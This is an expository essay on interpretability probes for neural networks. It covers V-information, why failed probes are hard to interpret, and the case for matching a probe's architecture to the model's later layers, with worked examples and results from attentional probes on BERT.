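# Matching a probe's expressivity to what a model's later layers can compute

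## Probes and what their failures mean

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer passes on for a given input are its activations. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one such list, hundreds or thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. These numbers are unlabeled, so nothing in them directly shows whether the model has registered, for example, that a restaurant review complains about the service.

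A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen concept from the activations of a model whose own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the probe and compared it to a thermometer, which can be inserted in many places without disturbing what it measures. When a probe succeeds, the concept can be read from the activations at that point, but failure is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough, and that nobody should conclude "not encoded" from it. Yet investigators often want to establish absence, for instance that a model for screening job applications does not encode the applicant's gender.

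### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect inputs with known labels, run the model on them, save the activations at one layer, fit the probe to part of the data and test it on the rest. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is a typical example. At every layer, it fits a logistic regression to 80% of the examples and tests it on the other 20%, with targets such as the arithmetic operation at each step of a worked maths problem.

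Logistic regression is the standard linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability p that the concept is present. Training looks for the weights with the lowest cross-entropy loss, which for a yes/no label y (1 or 0) is the average over examples of

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains probes with this loss on the activations at the last token of a sentence. With logarithms to base 2 the loss comes out in bits. A probe that gives the right label a probability of one half pays 1 bit; at 90% it pays 0.15 bits, and at 10% it pays 3.3.

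A probe can also have hidden layers, which make it a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and let it draw curved boundaries where a linear probe draws flat ones. A probe family, V, is the set of functions that a probe can compute with different settings of its weights. The probe's expressivity is the breadth of that set.

Researchers report a probe's loss, its accuracy, or its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher score than a randomly picked negative one (0.5 is guessing). Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses AUROC to compare probes at seven depths of two open language models, after averaging the activations over all the tokens of a text. A null result is a score no better than a guess made without the activations. Researchers often use a higher baseline, the score of a probe on plain word embeddings, and this can make a probe seem to fail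 even when the activations hold useful information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine activations that hold only the part-of-speech information that a word's identity leaves open. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe would score lower on these activations than on the word embeddings. They instead give the probe both and measure the improvement over the embeddings alone. Measured this way, part-of-speech information in the language model RoBERTa persists well into the later layers, though it had seemed to fade with depth.

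### Decodable, usable, used

Saying that a model "has" a concept at some layer can mean three things. The concept may be decodable, meaning that some classifier, however complex, can predict it from that layer's activations. It may be usable, meaning that a function the model's later layers could compute can predict it from those activations. And it may be used, meaning that it affects the model's output.

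*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses an example that separates information being present from its being usable. An army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computing power could extract the opponent's plans from them, but a reader with an ordinary computer and no key would learn nothing. Similarly, a concept can be decodable in principle from a layer's activations even though no later layer can extract it.

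Information that is usable but unused is easier to find in practice. Barez and colleagues point to "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which probes recovered, with high accuracy, concepts irrelevant to the model's task, and others in which deleting a property from the activations often left the model's predictions unchanged. So a probe's success does not show that the model uses the concept. A probe's failure could in principle show that the model does not use it, because what a component could extract sets an upper limit on what it does use, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. But it is difficult to find a probe whose failure shows that the concept is not usable.

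### Mutual information and V-information

Information theory gives the first two notions a quantity each. Let R be the activations and Y the concept. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks, the sum over labels of p(y) log₂(1/p(y)), which is 1 bit for a yes/no concept that is present half the time. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that R removes:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

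The definition doesn't limit how much computation the decoder can use, so a concept with positive mutual information counts as decodable even if decoding it takes an enormous amount.

The data processing inequality governs how this quantity changes with depth. If a layer computes R′ from R and from nothing else, then

I(R′; Y) ≤ I(R; Y)

Later layers cannot add information about the input. They can only keep it or lose it, and make what they keep easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it in time to run. (The inequality applies to a layer as a whole. In a transformer the vector at a single token can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from earlier tokens.)

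Language models satisfy the strict notion of decodability almost trivially. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same last-token activations in a decoder-only transformer, the usual kind that processes text from left to right. The proof assumes random initial weights and ordinary training by gradient descent. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token activations in any model they tested. Their algorithm SIPIT recovered 20-token prompts without error from the activations of GPT-2 Small. They conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails.

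A model's activations seem to preserve anything that the prompt itself settles, but recovering it can take computation that the later layers don't do. SIPIT recovers a prompt by guessing the next token, running the model on the guess and checking whether the activations match. On a Llama model with a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, it had to try about 270 candidates, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary, for each token of the prompt. The later layers of a model don't run this kind of search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise argues that the activations determine a single correct input, and that the difficulty is in computing it efficiently. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish one layer from another, since it is the same at every layer for any property of the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues give the extreme case of a code that assigns every sentence its own arbitrary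 integer, which has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's activations do.

V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced, puts the limits of the reader into the definition:

Hᵥ(Y | R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(y | r) ]

Iᵥ(R → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | R)

Here f(y | r) is the probability that a function f assigns to the label y given activations r, and E is the average over all inputs, not just a sample. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest average loss that functions in V reach or come arbitrarily close to. For a probe, V covers every setting of its weights. Hᵥ(Y) is the same infimum for functions that ignore the activations. The difference between the two infima is the largest reduction in uncertainty that any function in V can achieve.

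If V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. Enlarging V never raises the lowest loss that a function in V can reach. Training a probe is a search for the function with that lowest loss, so, as Hewitt and colleagues observe, an ordinary probing experiment that reports its loss in bits already estimates V-information. Xu and colleagues use the term "usable information" for any V. Usability as defined above is the special case in which V is the set of functions that the later layers could compute. V-information does not capture whether the model uses the information, because that depends on the later layers' actual weights.

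Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow with depth, just as decrypting a message makes it much more useful to an ordinary reader without adding to its content. Alain and Bengio measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Linear probes for the 1,000 image classes had an error rate of 99% on the raw input and 31% after the last block of layers, with the error falling almost continuously in between. Information can also become easier to read without any training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights reduced the error of linear probes from 8% to 2%.

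### An example with two signs

Suppose a layer has two activations, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The concept Y is whether the two signs differ. Y is true half the time, so its entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. The activations determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is also 1 bit.

A linear probe computes a total t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns it into a probability. Its loss is log₂(1 + eᵗ) on the two points where the signs agree and log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ) on the two where they differ. The four exponents are therefore

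w₁ + w₂ + b, −w₁ − w₂ + b, −w₁ + w₂ − b, w₁ − w₂ − b

and they add up to zero whatever the weights are. Because log₂(1 + eᵗ) curves upward, its average over several values of t is never less than its value at their average, which here is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. The best linear probe sets all its weights to zero and answers "50%" every time. It gains 0 bits.

Now give the probe two hidden ReLU units. A ReLU passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

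| x₁ | x₂ | Signs differ? | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | max(0, x₂ − x₁) | Half the sum of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last column, |x₁ − x₂|/2, is the concept itself, so the output layer only has to turn 0 into a confident "no" and 1 into a confident "yes". With a total of −10 for 0 and +10 for 1, the loss is below 0.0001 bits. Totals further from zero bring the loss as close to zero as one likes but never all the way, so zero is an infimum and not a minimum. The probe gains the full 1 bit.

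The choice of score also matters. Even when linear probes have no V-information about a concept, a linear classifier can cut off one corner of the square and classify three of the four points correctly, which gives it an accuracy of 75% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

Both probes were given the same activations and tested for the same concept, but only one recovered it. A null result always applies only to the family of probes tested. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the general point in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that activations encoding a concept in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it even though a linear probe can extract little of that information.

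### What can cause a null result

An unexpressive probe is one of six possible causes, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

A probe may fail because the information is missing. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues all but rules this out when a language model is probed for a property of its prompt. But many concepts are not properties of the prompt. It may be impossible to tell from a text who wrote it, for example, or whether what it reports is true. In image networks, even information about the input may be missing. Alain and Bengio mention reconstructions from late layers in which many details of the picture were completely gone.

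The family may be too weak, as the linear family was for the two signs.

A probe may have a training gap, meaning that it gains less information than its family allows because training went badly. This is a minor worry for a linear probe with cross-entropy loss, because the problem is convex and has no false minima. A probe with hidden layers can get stuck in one. If both ReLU units in the example end up computing max(0, x₁ − x₂), the probe can pick out only one of the two points where the signs differ, so it can gain at most 0.31 bits, though its family allows 1.

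A probe may fail because there is too little data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate of V-information from N examples is off by no more than a term that grows with the richness of the family V, plus 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where B bounds the size of the log-probabilities. With 2,000 examples (the size of Klein's training samples), B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.55 nats, or about 0.8 bits, while a yes/no concept carries at most 1 bit. This is a worst case, and real estimates tend to be much better, but the error typically shrinks only with the square root of N.

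A probe may fail because it reads the wrong token or layer, so a failure is evidence only about the token and layer tested. In a left-to-right model, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so in "the food was superb but the service was slow" the activations at "superb" can't reveal the complaint. The layer matters too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the final ones.

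Finally, the label may be badly defined. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75%, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and combining those two facts is the two-sign problem again, so the probe family could be blamed as much as the label. Labels can also produce spurious successes. Klein trained probes to detect sentiment about the service in restaurant reviews, using data in which sentiment about the food mostly matched. Among probes with equivalent AUROC on one model, rewriting only the remarks about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two service classes. Anyone who uses an earlier success to interpret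 a later failure therefore has to check which concept the earlier probe found.

Better optimisation, more examples, a search over layers and tokens, and more careful labels each help with one cause of probe failure. It is less clear which probe family would make a null result informative about the model. When a probe from a narrow family fails, one can always object that a broader family would have succeeded. But broader families are harder to train and need more data, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that if the family is unrestricted, a success may be due to the power of the probe rather than to the activations. Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing the family for reasons outside the theory of V-information, and decline to say which family is correct. The model itself could provide one such reason. Under the architectural bottleneck principle of Pimentel and colleagues,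 a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activations.

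## The case for matching the probe to the model

Before anyone probed a language model, neuroscientists were choosing decoders that resembled the neurons receiving a signal. They record the activity of a brain region while a person or an animal looks at two kinds of picture, then train a classifier to tell from the recording which kind was shown. If the classifier succeeds, the activity differs between the two kinds, but the rest of the brain may not be able to use the difference. Vision researchers call this the problem of "decoding from the retina". All the information the brain gets from the eyes passes through the retina, so a decoder of unlimited power could recognise objects from retinal activity, but this would not show that the retina itself recognises them.

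de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the problem to a confusion about who receives the information. Much of neuroimaging, they argue, asks how an experimenter can interpret the recorded activity, when the core question is how the rest of the brain can interpret it.

### Decoders as stand-ins for neurons

If a decoder works the way the receiving neurons do, the information it can extract is closer to what those neurons can extract. *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* reasons that the brain seems to spread information over the joint activity of many neurons, and that if it tells these patterns apart by adding up weighted inputs, a linear classifier performs the same kind of operation. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* uses logistic regression to tell words from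 nonsense words in recordings from the visual cortex of untrained monkeys. It likens the classifier's weights to the strengths of synapses and its decision boundary to the threshold at which a downstream neuron fires. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders* defends a linear readout partly because a downstream neuron might plausibly read a network that way.

This argument is weaker in the brain, partly because neurons may do more than add up their inputs. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* notes that real neurons respond to several features of a stimulus at once. An irrelevant feature can change their responses in a way that cancels their average preference for the relevant one, and when that happens the brain can't rely on a weighted sum. Likewise, in the example with two signs, x₁ is positive equally often whether the signs agree or differ. *Bridging Conflicting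 Views on Eye Position Signals* therefore seems right to treat a linear decoder as setting only a lower bound on what can be decoded.

The other weakness is that the experimenter rarely has the signal that the downstream neurons get. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues against inferring that the brain represents something because a biologically plausible classifier can decode it, since researchers seldom know which information the classifier picked up. Brain scans measure activity in blocks more than 2 mm across, while the columns of cells that code the tilt of an edge in the human visual cortex are about 2 mm wide. Classifiers can still decode tilt from the scans, and there are several competing explanations of how. Treating a low decoding score as a sign of missing information would also rank two visual areas in the wrong order for motion. Classifiers decode the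 direction of motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, although most cells in MT encode motion direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

Neither weakness applies fully to an artificial network, because a probe can receive exactly the numbers that the next layer receives, and the model's code specifies that layer's form. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) apply the neuroscientists' reasoning to such networks and argue that the right breadth for a probe depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who only wants to know whether a concept is predictable has no reason to limit the probe, but one who wants to know whether later stages could extract and use the concept needs a decoder that mimics that extraction. They write that a linear probe is often a reasonable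 approximation but is not faithful to most layer-to-layer transformations in language models, because those are nonlinear. They ask researchers to justify any limits they put on a probe, but they do not design a probe to match a particular layer.

### One principle in place of three

Pimentel and colleagues designed a probe matched to the model, and they present the architectural bottleneck principle as a way to connect three earlier, conflicting principles.

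The linearity principle, attributed to Alain and Bengio, holds that probes should be linear because a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer. If the final layer is a linear map followed by a softmax (a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1), then a probe that copies it is a linear probe, and the linearity principle agrees exactly with the principle of matching the probe to the model.

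According to the maximum information principle, a probe should measure all the information the activations contain and be as complex as that requires. A matched probe does this only if the component it copies can extract all of it.

The easy-extraction principle is to prefer the simplest probe that performs well. Pimentel and colleagues say that matching the probe to a model component controls for ease of extraction implicitly, because the component's capacity is limited. This is the loosest of the three connections, because a component can be far more complex than the simplest probe that performs well, and the architectural principle gives no reason to prefer the simpler one.

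The principle is attractive mainly because it answers the objection that a broader probe might have succeeded. If a matched probe fails and a broader one succeeds, the concept is decodable only by a function that the component could not compute, so the broader probe's success is no evidence that the component could use the concept.

### How the attentional probe works

Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads because syntax requires access to several words at once, and attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on, here called its parent. In "dogs chase cats", the verb is the root and the parent of both nouns.

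An attention head scores every pair of words with two matrices of learned weights, the key matrix K and the query matrix Q. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the activations at words i and j, the score is

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ (Q rⱼ)

Each matrix reduces a word's activations (768 numbers in the base version of BERT) to 64 numbers. The head multiplies the two shorter lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so it can compute things a linear probe can't. If x₁ in the two-sign example belonged to one word and x₂ to another, K could pick out x₁ and Q could pick out x₂. The score would be x₁x₂, which is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ.

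A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ′ exp(αᵢⱼ′)

The weights for word i add up to 1, so wᵢⱼ can serve as the probability that word j is the parent of word i. An extra vector represents an imaginary parent of the root. A real head would then use the weights to mix information from different words, but the probe needs only the weights.

Choosing each word's likeliest parent separately might produce a loop, in which two words are each other's parent. The probe therefore assigns probabilities to whole trees. It multiplies the weights of a tree's links and divides by the same product summed over all possible trees:

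q(a | r) = ∏ wᵢⱼ over the links in tree a / Σ over all trees a′ of ∏ wᵢⱼ over the links in a′

A sentence of 15 words, the average length in the English data, has about 29 quadrillion possible trees, but the matrix–tree theorem gives the sum over all of them without listing each one.

With three words, one can do the sum by hand. Suppose the head produces these weights, leaving out any weight that a word puts on itself:

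| Word | Parent: dogs | Parent: chase | Parent: cats | No parent (root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| chase | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| cats | 0.1 | 0.8 | – | 0.1 |

The correct tree's product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The products of all nine possible single-root trees add up to 0.66, so the probe gives the correct tree a probability of 0.512/0.66, or about 78%. Its loss is 0.37 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for a uniform guess among the nine trees.

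To train the probe, Pimentel and colleagues froze the language model, started K and Q at random values and adjusted them to lower this loss. For BERT that means learning 98,304 weights. The family V contains one function for every possible setting of K and Q, so it includes every function a head of that size could compute this way. The researchers describe the procedure as a reversed ablation. An ordinary ablation removes a component to see how much the model needs it. Here they keep everything below the component and test how well a component of that kind could do a chosen task.

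### What the probe found

The experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, small language models that came out before 2021 and that read text in both directions. To isolate what the activations contribute, Pimentel and colleagues measured the probe's gain over a version that saw only each word's position in the sentence. They also trained 50 more powerful parsers with varying settings, and used the best result to estimate the mutual information between a sentence and its tree. Dividing the probe's V-information by that estimate gives what they call the V-coefficient, the share of the available information that a function in V can extract:

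Cᵥ = Iᵥ(R → A) / I(R; A)

where A is the tree. For English the estimated mutual information was 31.2 bits per sentence. The results at each model's best layer were:

| Model | Layer | Bits the probe extracted | V-coefficient | Bits left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% | 3.2 |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% | 5.7 |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% | 3.5 |

The pattern was similar for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, though Turkish sentences, the shortest in the data, carried only about 15 bits each.

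The best argument for matching comes from a comparison with a narrower probe. Earlier researchers looked for syntax with structural probes, which use a single matrix where an attention head uses two. Pimentel and colleagues imitated these probes by setting K equal to Q. The score for a pair of words is then the same in both directions, so the probe can learn which words are linked, but the direction of the links depends only on which word it chooses as the root. This version recovered at most about 23 bits in English. A probe with the same form as an attention head could extract another 5 bits, which anyone relying on the narrower probe would have wrongly concluded that a head could not extract.

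In a control test, the attentional probe could not extract most of the tree from the activations of an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture, so the probe's power alone does not explain its success on the trained models.

Then they applied the formula for trees to BERT's own attention weights, with K and Q as trained. No head produced weights that strongly resembled a syntax tree. This does not show that BERT ignores syntax, because the heads might divide the work, each tracking a few kinds of link. But a head could encode nearly the whole tree even though none of BERT's actual heads do, so the first finding alone would have been poor evidence that BERT uses trees.

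Pimentel and colleagues present their figures as evidence that syntax is available. The figures also support the modest claim that about 3.2 bits of syntactic information per sentence are unavailable to any single head computing its attention weights from BERT's layer 7, whatever its K and Q. That claim depends on the parsers' estimate of the total and on how well the probe was trained, and two heads together might encode a tree that neither could encode alone.

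### Later uses

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a survey, still lists mirroring the model's architecture as a reason to use nonlinear probes, but few researchers, if any, seem to have applied the attentional probe to a current language model. Work on syntax has largely kept to other designs. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a structural probe, which looks for a subspace where distances between words reflect their distances in the syntax tree, and a polar probe, which also captures the direction and type of each link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses the same probe for every model, changing only the number of inputs. Of the models in that study, BERT adds information about word position to the activations themselves, whereas DeBERTa supplies it inside the attention computation. A probe matched to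 each model's heads would have to reflect that difference. Keeping the probe fixed makes the models easier to compare, but it also makes the scores a weaker measure of what each model's own components could extract.

Some recent probes reuse part of the model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trains a small MLP to correct the activations at a given layer, then applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to predict a token. This last step matches the model exactly, but the MLP isn't matched to the model's remaining layers, because the experimenters gave it 512 hidden units at every layer they tested, however many layers remained above. They use the gain over reading the activations directly to measure information that is present but not yet in a form the output matrix can read.

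*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* derives a probe family from the model's final layer in another way. If two models give every possible output the same score on every input, then, under certain conditions, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. The paper argues that such a change of coordinates should not affect a probe family, because otherwise a concept could seem present in one model and absent in the other. If a finite number of basic functions must also generate the family, only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. On a task about agreement between tokens, a probe that multiplies two linear readings of the activations beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) across several sizes of the Pythia language models. Matching in Pimentel and colleagues' sense, however, would allow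 only the linear probe here, because a linear final layer can't multiply two readings.

### From an upper bound to an absence claim

Pimentel and colleagues list as a limitation that their probe measures what a component could extract, not what it does extract. What it could extract is an upper bound on what it does, and they leave open how tight that bound is. This matters a great deal for a claim of presence. A head could extract 28.0 bits from BERT's activations, but it may actually extract all of them or none. A claim of absence needs only the upper bound. If a component could extract at most 0.1 bits about a concept, then it does extract at most 0.1 bits, whichever of its possible functions it computes.

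To see why the bound holds, let m(r) be what the model's later layers actually compute from activations r, and let g be a readout, a function that turns the result into a probability for each label. Together they form a single function from activations to probabilities. If that function belongs to V, its loss can't be lower than the lowest loss in V, so

Hᵥ(Y) − E[ −log₂ g(y | m(r)) ] ≤ Iᵥ(R → Y)

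The left side is how much the model's own computation reduces uncertainty about concept Y, and the right side is the most that any function in V could reduce it. If the right side is zero, the left side can't be positive.

The full argument from a failed probe to an absence claim runs as follows.

1. If the model uses the concept as encoded in these activations, its later layers at some stage compute something from which a readout can predict the concept better than a guess made without the activations.
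2. That computation, followed by the readout, is one of the functions in V.
3. If the V-information about the concept is zero, no function in V predicts it better than such a guess.
4. The trained probe comes close to the best performance that V allows.
5. The probe predicted the concept no better than such a guess.
6. Therefore the model does not use the concept as encoded in these activations.

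The third premise follows from the definition of V-information, and the fifth is the experimental result. The fourth covers practical causes of null results, such as too little data or bad optimisation, and becomes harder to defend as V grows. Pimentel and colleagues themselves warn that measuring V-information may be pointless for a family as large as all of BERT.

The first premise needs the words "at some stage". A model that outputs whether two signs differ uses the first sign, since flipping it always changes the output. But the output alone doesn't help anyone guess the first sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative whichever answer the model gives. A readout would have to recover the first sign before the model combines it with the second. V therefore has to include the intermediate steps of the later layers' computation as well as the end result. This is often easy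 to arrange for a family with the later layers' architecture, because each transformer layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so a layer that adds nothing passes them on unchanged.

The argument depends on the second premise, which people rarely state when they report that a probe "found nothing". For a linear probe, the premise is often false. Suppose the network with two ReLU units from the earlier example is the model rather than the probe. A linear probe finds no V-information in x₁ and x₂ about whether their signs differ, but the model's next layer computes whether they do. The inequality doesn't apply because the model's function is not in the linear family, so the null result is no evidence of what the model does.

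Matching can satisfy this condition without anyone knowing which function the later layers compute. A probe family with the same architecture as those layers contains the function for every setting of their weights, including the actual one. The family also has to contain the readout. For example, the attentional probe needed the tree formula to turn a head's attention weights into a probability for a tree. A probe that copied a component but had too weak a readout could miss a concept that the component had computed. Even a carefully matched probe can fail the condition, because a family that matches one component doesn't cover what several components compute together.

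Any family that contains the model's function gives a valid upper bound, but the broadest family gives one too high to be useful. With no restriction on V, a perfectly trained probe would never return a null result for a property of the prompt, because a language model's activations preserve the whole prompt. The matched family is broad enough to contain the model's function whatever its weights are, but narrow enough that its probes might be unable to detect some concepts.

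Because the matched family covers every setting of the weights, a null result would support a stronger conclusion than the sixth line states. It would suggest that the model doesn't use the concept and couldn't start using it if someone retrained only its later layers. This matters to anyone worried about what a model might do after further training. The weaker conclusion, that the model doesn't use the concept now, requires only that V contain the model's present computation and readout.

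### When every probe in a varied set fails

Philosophers have reached a similar distinction from the theory of representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something, and two of them correspond to decodable and usable. The state must carry information about the thing, which he defines as positive mutual information. The system must also be able to exploit that information, meaning that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who could use it only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit that information. (The other two conditions concern actual use: exploiting the information has to enable robust behaviour, and the state has to play a causal part in producing it.)

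Yetman uses a scavenger hunt to explain why a probe's power matters. Someone cleverer than me may be able to follow clues that I can't, so the success of a very powerful probe doesn't show that the model could use the information. If a child can follow the clues, surely I can too, which is why researchers prefer small probes. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) uses the same reasoning when it infers from a linear probe's success that later layers could, in principle, easily decode the information. But a child's failure doesn't show that I would fail, and Yetman concludes that one probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent.

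His remedy is to try many probes. If one carefully chosen probe succeeds, the information is there and the model can use it. If all of them fail, he writes, there is "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the model lacks information about both the concept and its correlates. In that case, the model probably relies on a strategy that involves no representation, such as looking up memorised answers.

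*The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) makes this argument about DINOv3-base, a vision model. Linear probes predicted physical quantities from its activations much less accurately for intense cases than for moderate ones. To find out whether the probes were too weak, the researchers tried a two-layer MLP and a small transformer, which also had substantially higher errors on the intense cases. They concluded that the linear probe's limits could not fully explain the failure. From these results and a separate analysis of the geometry of the activations, they also concluded that the model resolves the relevant variation poorly. They were right not to claim that the model lacks the information entirely, since higher error does not show that.

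Yetman's inference is strongest against the worry that a probe failed only because its training went wrong. One MLP may get stuck, but several different probes trained in different ways are less likely to all get stuck and miss the same concept. The inference is weaker as evidence that the information is missing, because he defines information as mutual information, and no set of practical probes can show that this is absent. At most, their failures can show that the concept isn't exploitable.

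Yetman recommends small probes because their successes are easy to interpret. But even if a varied set of small probes all fail to extract some information, the model's later layers might still be able to. Their failure is evidence against the model's own ability only if the set includes at least one probe that can compute whatever the later layers compute, which is what a matched probe is meant to do.

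## The cases for simple and for unrestricted probes

Many researchers choose a probe without considering the model's architecture. Some keep the probe as simple as possible, so that its success reflects the activations and not the probe. Others want the most powerful probe they can train, because a weaker one may miss information the activations contain. Both camps have argued mostly about what a probe's success shows, so we have to use their reasons for choosing a probe to work out what they should conclude when one fails.

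### Why probes are usually linear

Alain and Bengio base their case for linear probes on the last layer of an image classifier. Because that layer is linear, training pushes the activations just before it towards a form in which flat boundaries separate the classes. A linear probe measures how close an earlier layer has come to that form. But training puts this pressure directly on the last layer only, and they write that any linear separability in the middle layers is a by-product.

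A linear probe's failure to find a concept at a middle layer is poor evidence about the rest of the model, which may not need to make the concept linearly readable until the end, if ever. Pimentel and colleagues report that other researchers raised this objection to the linearity principle. The objection also follows from the matching view, because a linear probe doesn't test the nonlinear functions that later layers can compute.

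The argument for linear probes should be strongest at the last layer, but even there a linear probe can miss a concept that affects the output. Take the activations x₁ and x₂ from the two-sign example, and a final layer that gives three words these scores:

A: 5(x₁ + x₂)  B: −5(x₁ + x₂)  C: 5

The softmax gives about 99% of the probability to A or to B when the signs agree, but when they differ, A and B both score 0 and C gets about 99%. The model therefore picks C exactly when the signs differ, even though a linear probe gains 0 bits of information about whether they do. The final layer can detect the difference because it compares three scores, whereas a yes/no linear probe computes only one. A linear probe exactly matches the last layer only if its labels are the model's own output classes, as they were in Alain and Bengio's experiments.

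### The worry that the probe does the computing

A powerful probe may also compute a concept that the network hasn't, using other information in the activations. Suppose a network reads two digits from a picture and eventually outputs whether their sum is odd. At some layer it has recognised both digits but stores them separately. The sum is odd when exactly one digit is odd, so this is the two-sign problem again, and a linear probe fails. An MLP succeeds, but only by combining the digits, which the network hasn't done yet. The more a probe can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence of what the model has computed. A nonlinear probe for the colour of a stone in the Othello model may succeed for the same reason.

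People who prefer simple probes for this reason would call the linear probe's failure at that layer the correct result, because the network has not yet put the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But this result concerns only the format of that layer. The next layer might compute the answer, so the failure doesn't rule out that the model uses it.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a possible case of a probe combining separate features to produce a label. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. In phrases like "Environmental Systems Co.", an MLP probe often mislabeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately,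 then combined them.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it labels that have nothing to do with language. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word, and it has to guess for words that it didn't meet in training. They then define

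selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for ELMo's first layer show why accuracy alone can mislead:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorising, so its small advantage may have nothing to do with grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered memorisation by 12.2 points and accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

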